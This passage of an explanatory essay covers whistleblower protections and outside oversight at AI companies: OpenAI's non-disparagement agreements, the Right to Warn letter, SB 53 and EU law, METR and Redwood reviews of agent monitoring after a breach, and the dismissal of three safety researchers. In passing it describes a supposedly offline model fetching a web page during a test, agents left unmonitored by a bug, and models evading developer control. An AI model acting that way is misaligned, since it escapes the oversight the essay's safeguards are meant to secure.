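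Companies can also respond to public criticism by dissolving the team it came from. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at technology companies in which executives lose interest in a safety or ethics team and gradually cut its funding. Some members speak out, and the company then dissolves the team in a reorganization and announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility. The bystander effect suggests that fewer people will raise problems after that.

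### Paying people not to criticize

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed weren't allowed to mention the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

After the news site Vox reported the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it released former employees from the promise. Under the agreements, the company had lost its critics, and outsiders hadn't learned why they left.

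### Many names on one letter

In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. They also said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked companies to:

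- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

Every current OpenAI employee who signed the letter did so anonymously. That suggests they saw some risk in signing, though it doesn't show how large the risk was.

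*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition about slowing AI development, had far more signers, including 394 at OpenAI alone, according to Korbak and colleagues. Each signer is safer in a larger group. Suppose a company is willing to dismiss four signers as a warning to the rest and picks them at random. Each signer's chance of being dismissed is 31% if there are 13 signers and 1% if there are 394. A long list may also make each signer more confident that the letter will have some effect, because losing that many researchers would hurt the company.

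The first few signers don't get this protection unless the organizers keep all the names secret until, say, a hundred people have agreed to sign. An open letter also works only for views that hundreds of people share and can state in public, so it doesn't help a lone engineer who has seen a supposedly offline model fetch a web page. And an avoidant chief executive can thank everyone who signed, agree with the letter in general terms and postpone the practical questions.

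### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mainly forbid employers from punishing people for reporting certain things to certain recipients. Two sets of rules now cover some AI employees directly, and a bill in the US Congress would go further.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Cover breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Not yet law |
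| Who has protection | Employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees, job applicants and contractors | Employees, former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a serious danger |
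| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | The employer or the authorities, and in limited cases the public | Federal authorities, Congress or a superior |

SB 53 applies to developers of the models that take the most computing power to train. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model giving expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

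Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also run the anonymous channel described earlier, with its monthly updates. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors. This bypasses managers who might drop or soften a warning. A chief executive could still leave the concern unresolved, but the directors would have a record of it.

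If a dismissed employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This burden of proof helps employees most when the penalty leaves little evidence, such as reduced duties after an objection, although they still have to show that the report contributed to it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended clear whistleblower protections to the state's governor three months before he signed the law. It presented them mainly as a way to make the industry more transparent, which a law can do without getting anyone inside the company to make a decision.

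The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers many areas of law. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Three months is too long to wait if a test ends tonight, but employees may also go straight to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool, which an engineer in San Francisco can also use. It is much less certain that European law would protect that engineer from dismissal in California, because each EU country writes the directive's protections into its own employment law.

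### Dangers that break no law

The signers of *A Right to Warn* pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections concentrate on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The newer rules have narrowed that gap but not closed it. Suppose that the engineer who saw the web page works for a large California company, and that the chief executive has twice put off deciding whether to stop the test. The engineer's protection depends on details that have little to do with how dangerous the test is:

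- If the company's safety framework promises that such tests run offline, continuing the test may break SB 53, because the act requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The engineer can report that.
- If the framework promises offline testing only "as appropriate", there may be no breach to report. The engineer would then need reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic danger, and one web page is unlikely to be enough.
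- If the engineer normally works on computing efficiency and was watching the log for a colleague, SB 53's protections may not apply at all.

Stelling and colleagues found that hedged wording of the second kind is common. A company can therefore reduce its employees' legal protection by promising less.

The proposed federal act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, comes closer to addressing the problem of an avoidant leader. It would protect someone who reports a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, even if the danger involves no violation of law. Courts would still have to decide what counts as an appropriate response, and a company would argue, sometimes truthfully, that it was waiting for more evidence.

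Even a perfect law against retaliation would solve only part of the problem. In the earlier example of an avoidant leader, the engineer expected to gain 5 points by speaking up and lose 10, even with full protection from retaliation. Reporting to the attorney general helps only if the engineer thinks it is more likely to get results than another talk with the boss. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation, which might worry a company but wouldn't stop a test planned for that night.

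### Six days at OpenAI

Outside assessors can look for problems without an employee having to risk a career by reporting them. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to look for weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was the first time an outside evaluator had assessed a frontier developer's internal systems in this way. Among other problems, METR found that a bug had left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. METR's public report describes no procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused, so the case doesn't show what an assessor can do when a company is reluctant to act.

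In the summer METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examined the Hugging Face breach. Their team, which took no payment from OpenAI, spent six days there and received about 1,300 records of what agents did, including the agents' written reasoning. But the evaluators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms.

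The agreement with OpenAI limited the review to the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. The exclusions listed in Redwood Research's summary include whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, and how good the company's own investigation and planned repairs were. The evaluators also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. The review therefore doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's account of its staff, and nobody outside the company has established who received the advice on 27 June to let the test continue, or why the sighting in May didn't reach the people repairing the server.

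### Assessors who stay

Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators work inside AI companies continuously, with about the same access as the employees who assess risks there. Other industries already do something similar. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present.

Under the proposal, evaluators would read incident reports, interview staff and check whether people review and escalate monitoring alerts properly. That would cover much of what the Hugging Face review left out. They would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that embarrass it, and it would have to say publicly which recommendations it was adopting and why it was declining any important ones. A chief executive who avoids conflict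 would find it hard to get around the last requirement, because outsiders would also notice if the company didn't respond.

Serious or unresolved findings would go up the tiers described earlier. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the senior employee on the first tier may play down awkward findings or lack the influence to get them acted on. They also expect that including the government will be difficult while participation is voluntary, because the prospect of being reported may deter companies. The evaluators would have no power to stop a test. They might also become lenient after a year around a company's staff, so the proposal includes rotating them and making them wait before they take a job at a company they have assessed.

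Amodei and Altman have both committed to hosting such assessors, in Anthropic's case on an ongoing basis. Altman made his commitment on 12 September 2026, and on 9 October OpenAI said it was "actively finalizing contracts", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). A company can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become inconvenient. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

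The US government also wants auditors, but has relied on promises so far. In September 2026 several AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should measure.

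The usefulness of an audit depends a lot on those standards. An auditor who only checks that a company has a hotline, a safety team and an incident form could give a good grade to a company whose chief executive never decides on the concerns raised. The auditor would learn more by sampling old concerns, like the meeting objections described earlier, and finding out who decided on each one and how long it took.

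### The three dismissals

Outside assessors need employees who will talk to them. At the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the review of the breach.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. After they published their letter on 8 October, the company added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had disclosed, BNN Bloomberg reports. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and praised the three for their willingness to speak up. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to the contacts with METR.

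The researchers' accounts are more specific:

| Researcher | What seems to have been at issue | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, which he says OpenAI told him orally but not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing its rules for such an investigation |
| Balesni | Contacts with people outside OpenAI about keeping models possible to monitor | He discussed the work with directors and top executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
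| Wang | Access to an executive's e-mail, which she says was the reason OpenAI gave her | She had permission for recruiting, had asked for the access to end, and reported opening a sensitive message by mistake within minutes |

The researchers also deny having leaked information about a new model design to the press. During its investigation, OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Greenblatt was one of the people who reviewed the Hugging Face breach. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people who care about security use them routinely.

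OpenAI had other reasons to worry about secrecy. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). After such an incident, a company might react harshly to anyone who broke its information rules, including people whose opinions it welcomed.

In an earlier case with similar elements, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. *OpenAI #8*, a post by the blogger thezvi, covered his side that June. Aschenbrenner said the company accused him of leaking because he had asked outside researchers to comment on a safety document, after removing a sensitive detail. He believed that a memo he had sent to directors about weak security was a large part of the real reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns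 had led to it. The two disputes, more than two years apart, suggest that OpenAI has had trouble making clear what safety staff may share with outsiders, though they don't prove that it punishes critics.

In a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the communications around their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They asked the company to write down how staff may work with outside safety organizations. The three former employees have an interest in how people see their dismissal, and their letter names no colleague who has kept quiet because of it. But their claim is plausible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them. Morrison and Milliken argued that staff can wrongly blame a critic's misfortune on the criticism, and OpenAI's staff have little official information about the dismissals.

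Employees may stay silent with outside assessors even if an avoidant leader never intended it. Suppose an evaluator asks an employee whether managers answer safety reports. If the employee can't tell whether an honest reply would count as sharing sensitive information, it is safest to say nothing. SB 53 might not help, because it doesn't protect disclosures to a nonprofit evaluator. The company's rules or the assessment contract would have to provide that protection.

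### What is not public

OpenAI has not published the messages, the rules it says the researchers broke, or the findings of its investigation. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the three shared anything confidential, whether a supervisor had approved it, or whether the company treats other employees the same way when they break the same rules.

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. They requested answers to the letter's 11 sets of questions by 13 November.

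Questions from outside also have limits, because a company can leave out what the questioner doesn't know to ask about. According to Constantin, the lawmakers complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter about the breach didn't mention the two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring. *The New York Times* revealed those warnings four weeks later.
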